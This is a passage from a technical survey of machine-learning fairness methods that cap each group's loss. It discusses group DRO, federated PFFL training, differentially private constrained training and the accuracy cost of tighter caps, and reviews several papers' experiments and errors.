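In the example with three models, each constant exceeds the cap by 0.06 for one group, so its penalty is 0.0036α. Model R has no penalty, but its overall loss is 0.058 higher than the better constant's loss of 0.052. R therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once α exceeds about 16. A linear penalty, as in the ordinary Lagrangian, also lowers the total when a group is below its cap, which is why R never has the lowest total under that penalty.

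Boero and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap disappears and the successive networks approach the caps without averaging. Their proof requires the training in each round to come ever closer to the true minimum, which no one can verify for a large network. The method also can't use an ordinary weighted learner as it stands, because the penalty squares a group average.

They tested it on COMPAS with limits on how much predictions could change when a protected attribute changed. Switching the recorded gender changed 7.6% of predictions under the last network produced by ordinary multiplier training and 1.5% under theirs. A random mixture of the ordinary networks did about as well as the new method, which suggests that the new method's benefit is that it needs only one network. The test did not cap group loss.

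Equal-loss constraints are harder in this theory too. Barthakur and Chamon prove a comparable bound for equality constraints, but it has an extra term for how much the set of permitted networks changes when the targets change slightly. If a developer tightens a cap, every network that meets the new cap also meets the old one, whereas changing the target of an equality constraint gives a different set of networks with no such overlap.

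In practice, researchers don't train a network to its minimum loss between multiplier updates. Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data. Sagawa and colleagues updated their group weights at every gradient step, which slowed training by less than 5%. Both approaches worked in experiments, but the convergence proofs do not cover them for neural networks.

### When a network fits every training example

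A large network can often fit its training data perfectly. Its loss on every group is then close to zero, so it meets every cap in training and the multipliers shrink to zero. Reweighting makes no difference either, because a model with zero loss on each example minimises every weighted sum of the losses. Capped training therefore becomes ordinary training, and meeting the caps on the training data doesn't guarantee that the network will meet them on test data.

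The sampling bounds give no useful guarantee for a model class that can fit any pattern of labels on n points. Such a class has a Rademacher complexity of about 1/2, so the term 4R_n in the margin is about 2, while the loss never exceeds 1.

Sagawa and colleagues documented the problem in 2019 with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a form of minimax training that shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss. They used three datasets:

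- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The smallest group, water birds on land, has 56.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs with an implication and a negation word.

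Each group combines an attribute with a label, as in conditional bounded group loss. The networks were ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both small by current standards. After ordinary training, accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% for every group. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but the worst group did far worse:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
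|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

*Test accuracy for the worst group.*

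On CelebA, the network would have met a 1% cap on each group's error in training, yet it misclassified 59% of blond men in the test set. Group DRO with standard settings did not lower that error rate. Sagawa and colleagues say it is generally no better than ordinary training, though it did 17 points better on Waterbirds.

Group DRO became effective once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting all the data, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. Lowering one group's error could then raise another's, so the weights mattered again. Ordinary training under the same restrictions fit the small groups poorly. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ordinary training's. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

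Even then, small groups lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_a to each group's training loss, where C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Under a cap, the same correction would lower group a's training cap by C/√n_a.

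Fixed weights that gave every group equal influence did nearly as well as group DRO on the two image datasets. With both methods tuned, the fixed weights reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3%, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below group DRO (77.7%).

Later work found that multipliers can still be informative when the training loss is zero, if the objective is something other than the loss. Barthakur and Chamon trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They required zero loss on each class and minimised the size of the parameters. A large multiplier then marks a class that forces the network to become more complex. The multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the classes' test errors. Accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary training. A developer could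 use the multipliers to see which groups to worry about before any test. However, Barthakur and Chamon studied image classes instead of protected groups, and they did not prove that the pattern holds elsewhere.

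## When the data are spread across institutions or must stay private

So far the developer has had all the training examples in one place. Hospitals often can't share patient records, and a single hospital may have too few patients from a small group to train a good model for them. Federated learning lets institutions train one model without pooling their records. Each institution, called a client, improves the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server. Caps suit federated learning because clients can add up a group's loss without sharing records. But the numbers they send can still reveal something about individuals. Hiding this requires adding random noise, which distorts the losses of small groups most.

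### A cap in each institution or across all of them

Suppose two hospitals of equal size use the same model. At the first, 90% of patients belong to group A and the model has a loss of 0.05 for both groups. At the second, 90% belong to group B and the loss is 0.15 for both. Although the groups have equal losses within each hospital, group A's loss over all patients is 0.06 and group B's is 0.14, because most of group B attends the hospital where the model does worse.

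Unlike equality of losses, a cap that a shared model meets at every hospital also holds overall, because a group's loss over all patients is a weighted average of its losses at the hospitals. A model that meets a cap overall can still exceed it at one hospital. In the example, both groups meet a cap of 0.14 overall but exceed it at the second hospital. Local caps are therefore stricter, and they can raise the overall loss or leave no model that meets them all. They are also harder to check, because each hospital has data on only part of each group.

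Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedFACT* that fairness across a hospital network helps disadvantaged groups, but that fairness at each hospital also matters because each one uses the model locally and has its own legal duties. Their method gives every client, such as a hospital, its own classifier and limits the gaps between groups both locally and globally. A developer could combine local and global caps on group error in the same way, with a separate multiplier for each group at each hospital.

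A global cap requires little communication. Each client adds up its losses for a group, and the server adds the clients' totals and divides by the size of the group. Wang et al. (2024), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, prove that summary statistics from clients are enough to measure many other fairness criteria. Training is harder for criteria that compare groups. According to Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, the penalties for such criteria typically compare distributions across all clients and do not split naturally into one term per client. Their method tracks the missing information with little extra communication. A cap does not require this tracking when the multipliers are fixed, because the Lagrangian is then a weighted sum of losses, which can be split by client.

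### The PFFL algorithm

Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Provably Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, adapted the centralised exponentiated-gradient algorithm to this setting. The version that Hu and colleagues published at a 2024 conference calls it PFFL. It builds on FedAvg, a standard federated method in which clients train locally and the server averages their changes. With K clients and m_a examples of group a among them, it works as follows:

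1. The server gives each group a score of zero and converts the scores into multipliers λ_a, whose sum stays below a limit B, as in the centralised algorithm.
2. It sends the current model to the clients, along with the multipliers.
3. Each client takes J gradient steps on its own records. The objective is its average loss plus a penalty that weights each group's loss by λ_a.
4. Each client returns the change in the model's parameters and one number per group, r_{a,k} = (its total loss on group a)/m_a − ζ_a/K.
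5. The server averages the parameter changes and adds the result to the model. Steps 2 to 5 run T times.
6. The server adds up the numbers r_{a,k} for each group, which gives the group's excess over its cap. It raises or lowers the group's score in proportion and computes new multipliers. The whole cycle runs E times.
7. The server averages the parameters of all the models from the E × T rounds. It returns this average if every group's training loss is at most ζ_a + (M + 2ν)/B, and null otherwise.

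Here M is an upper bound on the overall loss, and ν is the same tolerance as in the centralised algorithm. The output is a single model, so it involves no random draw. To use conditional caps, clients treat each combination of group and label as a separate group.

Step 3 of PFFL's pseudocode uses the gradient of the groups' losses over all clients, which no client can compute alone. If each client substitutes the gradient of its own share, r_{a,k}, the server's averaging divides the effect of the multipliers by K. Each client therefore has to multiply that part of its gradient by K.

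### What the theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem bounds the distance from a saddle point by two errors. The first comes from incomplete federated training and shrinks roughly as (ln T)/T. It is larger when the clients' data differ more and when clients take more local steps between rounds. The second comes from the multipliers and is the bound from the centralised proof, adjusted for the largest possible excess over a cap and with E × T as the number of rounds. E × T looks too high by a factor of T, because the algorithm updates the multipliers only E times.

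The theorem requires each client's loss to be smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Logistic regression generally needs a penalty on large coefficients to satisfy this, and neural networks don't satisfy it. The proof also assumes that gradients are bounded and that every client participates in each round, although the published algorithm lets the server pick a subset.

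The guarantee resembles the centralised one. If some model meets the caps on the training data and the algorithm has reached its tolerance, the returned model's overall loss is, with high probability, within 2ν plus sampling error of the best the caps permit. Each group's loss exceeds its cap by at most (M + 2ν)/B plus sampling error. Unlike the centralised theorem, this one does not loosen the training caps first, so a null result applies only to the training data.

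Hu and colleagues conclude that the guarantee weakens as the number of clients grows, because their sampling error for group a includes the term

(M/m_a) × √(K ln(2|A|/δ)/2).

The printed term can't be right in general, because with one client it would shrink as 1/m_a, while the sampling error of an average shrinks only as 1/√m_a. McDiarmid's inequality, the standard tool for this step, gives M × √(ln(2|A|/δ)/(2m_a)). This does not depend on the number of clients K, so dividing the same examples among more clients doesn't weaken this part of the guarantee. For two groups, 95% confidence, M = 1 and 10,000 group members spread over 50 clients, the printed term is about 0.001 and the corrected one about 0.015.

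Large differences in client size create a mismatch between PFFL's training constraint and its theorem. PFFL gives each client equal weight in the overall loss, so a hospital with 20 records counts as much as one with 20,000. The theorem's population also weights clients equally, but the training constraint weights examples equally. Suppose hospitals with 9,000 and 1,000 patients each have half their patients in group B, with group B losses of 0.05 and 0.15. Group B's loss is then 0.06 in the training constraint and 0.10 in the theorem's population. A cap of 0.08 holds in training but fails in that population, however much data there is. Weighting clients by size throughout would remove the mismatch.

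### The experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks:

| Dataset | Clients | Model | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment (US census survey) | 50, one per state | Logistic regression | Race |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 50 at first, 472 in a later version | Four-layer neural network | Gender |
| COMPAS (reoffending, later version only) | 10 | Logistic regression | Gender |

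The researchers divided CelebA and COMPAS among the clients by hand. In the first version's experiments, they kept the protected attribute out of the features and reported the results only as plots. On both ACS Employment and CelebA, PFFL had a clearly lower maximum group loss than unconstrained FedAvg and higher test accuracy.

They also found that, on ACS Employment, local caps led to a higher maximum group loss than global caps at the same accuracy. Local caps still beat FedAvg in accuracy and maximum group loss on both datasets, contrary to an earlier finding that local fairness constraints were of little use.

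PFFL matched or beat FedMinMax, a federated minimax method, on ACS Employment and CelebA. This is a weak test, because FedMinMax's objective is a special case of PFFL's with B = 1, every cap at zero and the overall loss left out, and a search over many settings has an advantage over one fixed setting. On COMPAS, with each client treated as a group, PFFL did about as well as q-FFL, a method for evening out performance across clients.

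The 2024 version adds a linear regression experiment on synthetic data with noisy labels in one group. In another case of levelling down, FedFair, which limits the difference between group losses, gave both groups a higher loss than PFFL and left roughly the same gap between them.

### Why the capped models were also more accurate

Adding a constraint cannot reduce the lowest achievable training loss, because the unconstrained search already includes every model that meets the caps. The higher accuracy must have another cause, and several are possible.

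Hu and colleagues selected settings by their test results. They tried eight values of B and up to seven values of the cap, or up to 56 combinations per dataset. For a given test error, they kept the combination with the lowest maximum group loss. Later plots show only the combinations that no other beat on both measures. FedAvg has neither setting to tune. If 56 models all had a true accuracy of 80%, the test set had 1,000 people, and the models' errors were independent, the best measured accuracy would be about three percentage points too high by chance. Real models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, and it shrinks further on large test sets.

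FedAvg may also have been easier to beat because it hadn't finished training. Both methods ran for a limited number of rounds. PFFL's multipliers, which can sum to as much as 500, make the gradients much larger, so the capped model moves further in the same number of rounds unless the developer lowers the learning rate to match. The convergence theorem assumes a learning rate lowered by a factor of 1 + B.

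The two objectives also weight people differently. FedAvg as defined here minimises an average over clients, so a resident of Wyoming counts far more than a resident of California. PFFL's penalty counts every member of a group equally. If test accuracy is measured on everyone pooled together, the penalty brings the training objective closer to it.

Finally, a model with a higher training loss can still make fewer errors or do better on new data. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the neural network on CelebA than for logistic regression on census data from 50 states, where the model has few parameters and many examples. To separate these explanations, one would compare the training losses of both methods after full training and choose the settings on data outside the test set.

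The caps in these experiments also worked more as settings to tune than as limits. The search included B = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With these values, if losses lie between 0 and 1, the final check allows an excess of at least 1, so it can never return null. The search also included caps of zero, which a model can meet only if it makes no errors. The 2024 paper's more cautious claim, that the method improves the worst group's performance "without drastically compromising the overall utility", is easier to accept.

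### What privacy adds

Federated learning keeps records at each institution but does not guarantee privacy. If a hospital has only one patient from some group, the group loss it sends to the server reveals that patient's loss. The finished model can also leak information about the people in its training data.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set of outcomes O,

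P[outcome in O with the first dataset] ≤ e^ε × P[outcome in O with the second] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits ("clips") each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum.

The noise has to hide any one person's contribution, so its size does not depend on the size of the group. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a developer releases a group's total loss once with ε = 1, the standard Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. This changes the average loss by about 0.014 in a group of 100 people and by 0.00014 in a group of 10,000. Training has to measure the losses many times, and if 100 measurements share the same total ε equally, the noise in each is 100 times as large.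 For the small group's average that is about 1.4, which is more than the whole range of the loss. With tighter privacy accounting, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, but it is still 100 times as large in the small group's average as in the large group's.

When each client adds its own noise, the combined noise grows with the number of clients, unlike the sampling error. If 50 hospitals each add noise before sending a total, the combined noise is about seven times as large as when one trusted server adds it.

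### Private limits on prediction rates

In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) developed RaCO-DP, a private method for training models under limits on prediction rates, such as a false negative rate or the gap in selection rates between groups. They consider only upper limits, because exact equality is generally infeasible under differential privacy. This is another reason to cap each group's loss rather than require equal losses.

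DP-SGD must clip each person's contribution separately, but a group's rate depends on how many members of the group are in the batch. So at each step, RaCO-DP counts the predictions for each group and class and adds noise to the counts. It uses the same noisy counts to calculate each person's gradient and to update the multipliers, so the multiplier update adds no privacy loss. Counting by group and true label would let a developer cap each group's false negative rate.

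The convergence bound depends on n × ε, where n is the size of the smallest group. Ignoring logarithms, halving n has the same effect on the bound as halving ε. One part of the bound shrinks as (nε)^(−1/3) and another as (nε)^(−1/4), so halving the slower part takes 16 times as much data. The bound guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help much. It does not guarantee that the model meets the limits.

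The method worked well on large datasets. On CelebA with ε = 1, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy, compared with 95% without privacy, and its prediction rates for the two genders differed by 10 percentage points. On a heart disease dataset, an ordinary model was 90% accurate but missed 90% of the cases. With a limit on false negatives, the model missed 60% of the cases with privacy and 58% without, both at 87.5% accuracy.

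Stronger privacy affected fairness more than accuracy. On the Adult income data, accuracy fell from about 85% at ε = 1 to 82% at ε = 0.1 and 80% at ε = 0.01. The confidence interval for the gap between groups widened from about 0.05 to 0.10 between the last two settings, and the average gap rose by as much as 0.15.

Gradient clipping can prevent a model from meeting an error limit even without noise. Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on the Adult data and added no noise. The rate stayed above 60% when the maximum gradient length was 2 or less, and the model met the limit only once the maximum reached 12.5. A higher maximum requires more noise for the same privacy, so a developer can't simply remove the clipping.

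### Private training for the worst group

Clipping also interferes with the reweighting used to enforce caps. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) studies this problem for minimax training. If a group makes up 1% of the data and should have half the total weight, each of its examples needs a weight of 50. Clipping the weighted gradient to the usual maximum length can cancel most of this extra weight.

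Their method, ASC, instead changes how often it samples each group. A group with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40% of every batch. Frequent sampling exposes a small group's members more, so ASC lowers the maximum gradient length for that group until the privacy loss per step is the same for all groups. Every few steps it measures the groups' losses with added noise and updates the weights. The privacy guarantee covers people's features and labels but not their group membership.

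The experiments used ε = 1 and three datasets: handwritten digits with few examples of the digit 8, CelebA grouped by gender and hair colour, and bank applications grouped by fraud and age. Each cell gives the accuracy for the worst group, then the average over groups.

| Method | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2%, 86.3% | 64.4%, 75.9% | 46.3%, 57.8% |
| Reweighted losses with clipping | 62.8%, 74.7% | 28.3%, 72.5% | 44.9%, 56.2% |
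| DP-SGD | 20.4%, 84.8% | 16.7%, 67.8% | 0.9%, 50.0% |
| One group per step, batch size proportional to group size | 7.5%, 22.0% | 34.0%, 64.2% | 35.7%, 54.3% |

ASC did best throughout, but its 46.3% on bank fraud is worse than tossing a coin for each application, which would be right half the time in every group. The averages also count each group equally, regardless of size. DP-SGD labelled almost every application as honest, which gives an average of 50% over the groups but a high share of correct decisions when fraud is rare. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues say ASC does not sacrifice average accuracy, but this may not hold for accuracy over the whole population.

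Sampling a small group more often cannot fully make up for its size. In long training runs, sampling a group ten times as often requires cutting the maximum gradient length to about a tenth, so the group's size still limits its total influence per step.

Neither method trains a model under bounded group loss, though a developer could replace ASC's minimax weights with multipliers for the loss caps. Checking a finished model privately is much easier, because it takes only one measurement per group. With two groups, 1,000 fresh examples in each, publicly known group sizes and ε = 1, the privacy noise adds about 0.003 to the sampling margin of 0.043. With 50 examples in each group, the noise adds about 0.06 to a margin of 0.19.

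## What the cap costs in overall accuracy

A cap does not raise overall loss if the unconstrained model already meets it. Once the cap binds, tightening it raises the lowest achievable overall loss, slightly at first and then by increasing amounts. The size of the increase in a real application is less clear, because few experiments have measured it. Diana and colleagues ran the most detailed ones, but their trade-off curves come from training data.

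### The price of a tighter cap

In the two-group example, a constant prediction c has an overall loss of 0.0456 + (c − 0.38)², where 0.0456 is the unconstrained minimum. Under a common cap ζ, the constant must lie within √(ζ − 0.02) of group B's mean, 0.7. For any ζ between 0.06 and 0.1224, the cap therefore adds

(0.32 − √(ζ − 0.02))²

to the overall loss.

| Cap | Constant c | Loss of group A | Overall loss | Added by the cap | Multiplier λ_B |
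|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1224 or more | 0.380 | 0.0264 | 0.0456 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.417 | 0.0337 | 0.0470 | 0.0014 | 0.13 |
| 0.0825 | 0.450 | 0.0425 | 0.0505 | 0.0049 | 0.28 |
| 0.07 | 0.476 | 0.0511 | 0.0549 | 0.0093 | 0.43 |
| 0.06 | 0.500 | 0.0600 | 0.0600 | 0.0144 | 0.60 |

Lowering the cap from 0.1224 to 0.10 reduces group B's loss by 0.0224 and raises the overall loss by only 0.0014. Lowering it from 0.07 to 0.06 reduces group B's loss by 0.01 but raises the overall loss by 0.0051.

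The multiplier is the slope of this curve. At a cap of 0.0825 it is 0.28, so lowering the cap by another 0.001 raises the overall loss by about 0.00028. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price. Training produces the multipliers anyway, so a developer can estimate how much a slightly tighter cap would raise the overall loss without training again. This works only if training has converged, because the starting multipliers don't measure that effect.

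The price is a net figure, because group B's own gain is part of the overall loss. When group B's loss falls by 0.001, the overall loss falls by 0.0002, since the group makes up a fifth of the population. If the overall loss nevertheless rises by 0.00028, group A must have added 0.00048 to it, which means a rise of 0.0006 in group A's own loss. In general, for each unit by which group B's loss falls, group A's loss rises by

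(share of B + λ_B) / (share of A).

This ratio is 0.25 at the unconstrained model, 0.6 at a cap of 0.0825 and 1 at a cap of 0.06. The first small step barely lowers overall accuracy because each member of group A loses a quarter of what each member of group B gains, and group A has four times as many members.

Overall loss also rises at an increasing rate as the cap tightens in other problems, provided that randomised predictors are allowed. For example, a predictor that chooses at random, with equal probability, between the best models for caps of 0.10 and 0.06 meets a cap of 0.08, and its overall loss is halfway between theirs. The best model for a cap of 0.08 is at least as good as this mixture, so the curve of overall loss against the cap never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The same holds without randomisation if the loss is convex and averages of models in the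 class are also in the class. The curve can have steps if the model must be a single decision tree.

Overall loss rises faster as the cap tightens, so the rate of increase at the current cap gives a bound on the effect of larger changes. At a cap of 0.0825, loss rises at a rate of 0.28 per unit of tightening. Tightening the cap to 0.06 therefore adds at least 0.28 × 0.0225 = 0.0063 to the overall loss, and the actual increase is 0.0095. Loosening the cap to 0.10 reduces the loss by at most 0.0049, and the actual reduction is 0.0035.

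A cap raises the overall loss more when one group is small. If group B were 5% of the population instead of 20%, the unconstrained constant would be 0.32 and the overall loss 0.0276. A cap of 0.06 would still require the constant 0.5, so the overall loss would more than double, to 0.06. If the groups were equally large, the same cap would not raise the overall loss.

The curve can also become very steep near the lowest feasible cap. In the variant with noisier labels in group B, the lowest feasible cap is 0.20, and meeting it raises the overall loss from 0.0816 to 0.1840. A cap of 0.21 raises the loss only to 0.1300. Loosening the cap by 5% removes more than half of the increase, because the last small improvement for group B requires a large move away from the constant that suits group A.

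### When the cost disappears

A cap can raise the overall loss when one model has to compromise between groups. If the attribute is an input and the class is flexible enough to fit each group separately, the unconstrained model already gives every group its lowest achievable loss. A cap then either leaves the overall loss unchanged or is impossible to meet. In the two-group example, fitting each group separately lowers the overall loss from 0.0456 to 0.02.

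Just adding the attribute to a linear model does less. Each group gets its own intercept, but every other feature has the same coefficient for all groups. If school grades predict success more strongly in one group than in another, the single coefficient for grades is still a compromise between them.

The law may also prevent a model from using the group attribute. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on attributes such as race or sex, and that lawyers commonly read it as forbidding separate models for different groups. Automated hiring systems typically apply one model to all applicants for similar reasons.

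Other features can provide much of the same information as group membership. Suppose the model in the example has a yes-or-no feature that matches a person's group 90% of the time in both groups. The unconstrained model then predicts about 0.58 for people whose feature points to group B and 0.31 for everyone else. Group B's loss falls to 0.049 and group A's to 0.028. This model already meets every cap in the table above, so the caps don't increase the overall loss, which is 0.032, lower than any constant prediction can achieve.

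A more flexible model class helps only as far as the features allow. If people with identical features have different average outcomes depending on their group, no function of those features can match both averages, however complex it is. The remaining options are to find better features or accept lower overall accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues advise developers to analyse any substantial trade-off because, like an infeasible cap, it may point to a problem with the data.

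### What limited data do to the trade-off

The curves so far describe the whole population, but a developer has only a sample. Fallah and colleagues study how working from a sample changes the trade-off for linear regression with two groups. Each group has its own true coefficients, but the same model must be used for both.

The fairness-accuracy frontier is defined by three numbers: the two group losses and the gap between them. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Because the gap counts separately, the frontier can include a model that is worse for both groups than another model but has a smaller gap. This happens when the groups' noise levels differ by more than the extra loss from using the other group's best model. In the noisier variant, the noise levels differ by 0.18 and using group B's best constant raises group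 A's loss by only 0.16, so the equal-loss constant of 0.725 is on the frontier. A capped optimum is never worse for both groups than another model, because it is always Pareto efficient.

Ordinarily, every point on the frontier, including the capped solutions, minimises some weighted average of the two group losses. In the original example, a cap of 0.0825 corresponds to weights of 0.625 on group A and 0.375 on group B.

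Fallah and colleagues show that estimation error affects this weighted average much less than it affects each group's loss. For a small error, the weighted average rises with the square of the error, while each group's loss changes in proportion to it. Suppose an unlucky sample leads to the constant 0.44 instead of 0.45. The weighted average, which is the training objective, rises by only 0.0001, so a developer who looks only at that would see almost no change. But group A's loss falls by 0.0029 and group B's rises by 0.0051, which takes group B over the cap.

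Under some simplifying assumptions, and with enough data, such shifts leave a given group better off than intended in nearly half of all samples and worse off in the rest. If a group's intended loss is exactly at its cap, its actual loss would exceed the cap in about half of all samples. However, the analysis fixes the weights in advance. A developer who trains with caps also has to estimate the weights, which adds another source of error.

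Estimation error raises the loss of both groups on average, and the increase is not necessarily larger for the smaller group. Both groups use the same model, so its estimation errors affect both. In simulations with 15 features and 30 examples per group, loss increased more for the group whose features were 2.5 times as spread out. When the features were equally spread out and the groups had 50 and 30 examples, both losses rose by roughly the same amount.

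The expected loss added by estimation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the developer already knows how each group's features vary, for example from a large file of applications without outcomes, this loss does not depend on how much the groups' true coefficients differ. Otherwise, it includes a second term that grows with the square of that difference. The best way to divide data collection among the groups therefore depends on whether the feature distributions are known. If they are, most of the data should come from groups with more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If they are unknown and the groups' coefficients differ greatly, the data should be split more evenly.

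Fallah and colleagues also bound the error along the entire curve at once. The gap between intended and actual group losses shrinks roughly as 1/√n for each group, and the bound holds even if the developer picks a point after seeing the fitted models. This supports tracing the curve before choosing a cap, if both groups have enough data. The results cover linear models, with an extension to models such as logistic regression, and the experiments use only simulated data.

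### Measured trade-offs

When Agarwal and colleagues introduced bounded group loss, they did not measure its effect on overall accuracy. They ran their experiments only under statistical parity, on income, law school and crime data. They reduced disparity considerably with little effect on the overall loss, except on the crime data, where the trade-off was more substantial. These results do not carry over to caps on group loss, because statistical parity restricts a model's predictions rather than its errors.

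Diana and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. They first ran their minimax algorithm to find the lowest feasible cap and the highest group error of the unconstrained model. They then trained capped models for a series of values in between and connected the results, since a mixture of two models can reach any point on the line between them. Their experiments used these datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Groups | Prediction |
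|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | 133 | largest racial group in the community | violent crime rate |
| Bike | 8,760 | 19 | season | hourly bike rentals in Seoul |
| COMPAS | 4,904 | 9 | race and sex | reoffending within two years |
| Marketing | 45,211 | 48 | job | subscription to a bank deposit |
| Internet Traffic | 50,790 | 112 | network protocol | normal or hostile connection |

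The features always included the group labels. Where the law forbids this, the cost of a cap could be higher than in these experiments.

On the Communities and Crime dataset, the models were linear regressions with squared error, so the theory applies exactly. Overall error rose along a convex curve as the cap tightened. In the unconstrained model, communities with a white plurality had the lowest error, 0.005, and communities with a Black plurality had the highest. In the minimax model, the highest error fell to slightly under 0.02. Three of the four groups then had nearly the same error, and the error for white-plurality communities had almost quadrupled, to slightly below that of the other three.

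The paper gives the starting error for Black-plurality communities as 0.3, which is probably a misprint for 0.03. An error of 0.3 would be worse than predicting 0.5 for every community, which has a squared error of at most 0.25 on labels scaled from 0 to 1, as Agarwal and colleagues scaled them. The figure also conflicts with the minimax result unless the group is very small. The minimax model's overall error is below 0.02, and the unconstrained model's cannot be higher, so a group with an error of 0.3 could make up at most 7% of the data, or about 106 communities. If the true figure is 0.03, the minimax model cut the highest group error by about a third rather than by more than 90%.

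**Marketing.** The trade-off curve for log loss was again convex, and the curve for classification errors had a similar shape. The paper shows both only as plots, so it gives no number for the overall accuracy lost at a particular cap.

On the COMPAS data, the cap applied to each group's false positive rate. With no cap, the highest rate in any group was about 0.37. A cap of 0.05 led to an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero led to 0.44.

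Without a cap, the overall error was probably about 0.31, judging by the group errors in another experiment on the same data. If so, the first 0.32 of the reduction in false positives raised overall error by about 0.08, or 0.25 per unit of reduction. The last 0.05 raised it by 0.05, or 1 per unit. This fits the theory's prediction that each further reduction adds more overall error.

The overall error also understates the change. Predicting that nobody will reoffend meets a cap of zero, so the error of 0.44 at that cap is probably close to the share of people who did reoffend. If so, the model with a cap of 0.05 missed at least 82% of those who reoffended. Diana and colleagues present the cap of 0.05 as an attractive middle option with an overall error of "only 0.39", but a court would also want to know about the missed cases.

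**Minimax and equal errors.** In an experiment on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex at the same time, the minimax model had a highest group error of about 0.325, and other groups had errors as low as 0.295. The model trained for equal errors had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group, at least five percentage points higher than each group's error under minimax training.

Both runs used a paired regression classifier, which fits one linear regression to the loss from predicting 0 and another to the loss from predicting 1, then picks the label with the lower predicted loss. It can handle the negative weights that equal errors require, but it does not minimise the classification error exactly, so some of the difference may come from training. If the groups were separate, one could in principle reach equal errors of 0.325 by deliberately worsening predictions for the groups with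 lower error. Overlapping groups make this harder, because worse predictions for women also raise the error of every racial group that includes women. The experiment does not separate the effect of training from the effect of overlapping groups.

On the Bike data, linear regression allowed a cleaner comparison because the weights happened never to become negative. Requiring equal errors instead of minimax errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left the other two seasons' errors unchanged.

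All the trade-off curves show errors on the training data. This matters most for Communities and Crime. With 133 features and 1,594 examples, an ordinary linear regression would be expected to have roughly 18% higher error on new data than on its training data. The gap is probably larger for a small group with a large weight, because the fit then depends on fewer examples. The curves may therefore understate the group errors that strict caps would produce on new data.

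The held-out tests set aside 25% of the data and covered only minimax models on two of the larger datasets. On Bike, where each season has about 2,200 hours of data, training and test errors were nearly identical. On Internet Traffic, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 in testing, and the group with the highest error also changed. The difference is tiny in absolute terms, but the model would have met a cap of 0.0025 in training and exceeded it in testing.

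Held-out results for capped models come mainly from the federated learning experiments of Hu and colleagues. The capped models in those experiments were more accurate than the unconstrained ones, probably for reasons other than the cap. For large neural networks, a curve measured on training data would be useless, because a network that fits every training example appears to meet any cap without losing overall accuracy.

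### Evidence from related methods

Experiments with equal-loss constraints give some idea of how much fairness reduces overall accuracy on different datasets. Khalili and colleagues trained models with a limit on the gap in loss between Black and white people and measured the results on test data, averaged over five random splits. The law school data contain 18,285 white and 1,282 Black students, and the task is to predict first-year grades. The Adult data contain 41,961 people, of whom 4,585 are Black, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the overall test loss for their main algorithm, with the measured gap in brackets.

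| Data and model | Loss function | No gap allowed | Gap of 0.1 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, linear regression | squared error | 0.919 (0.070) | 0.856 (0.135) |
| Law school, neural network | squared error | 0.912 (0.076) | 0.852 (0.145) |
| Adult, logistic regression | log loss | 0.352 (0.034) | 0.344 (0.111) |

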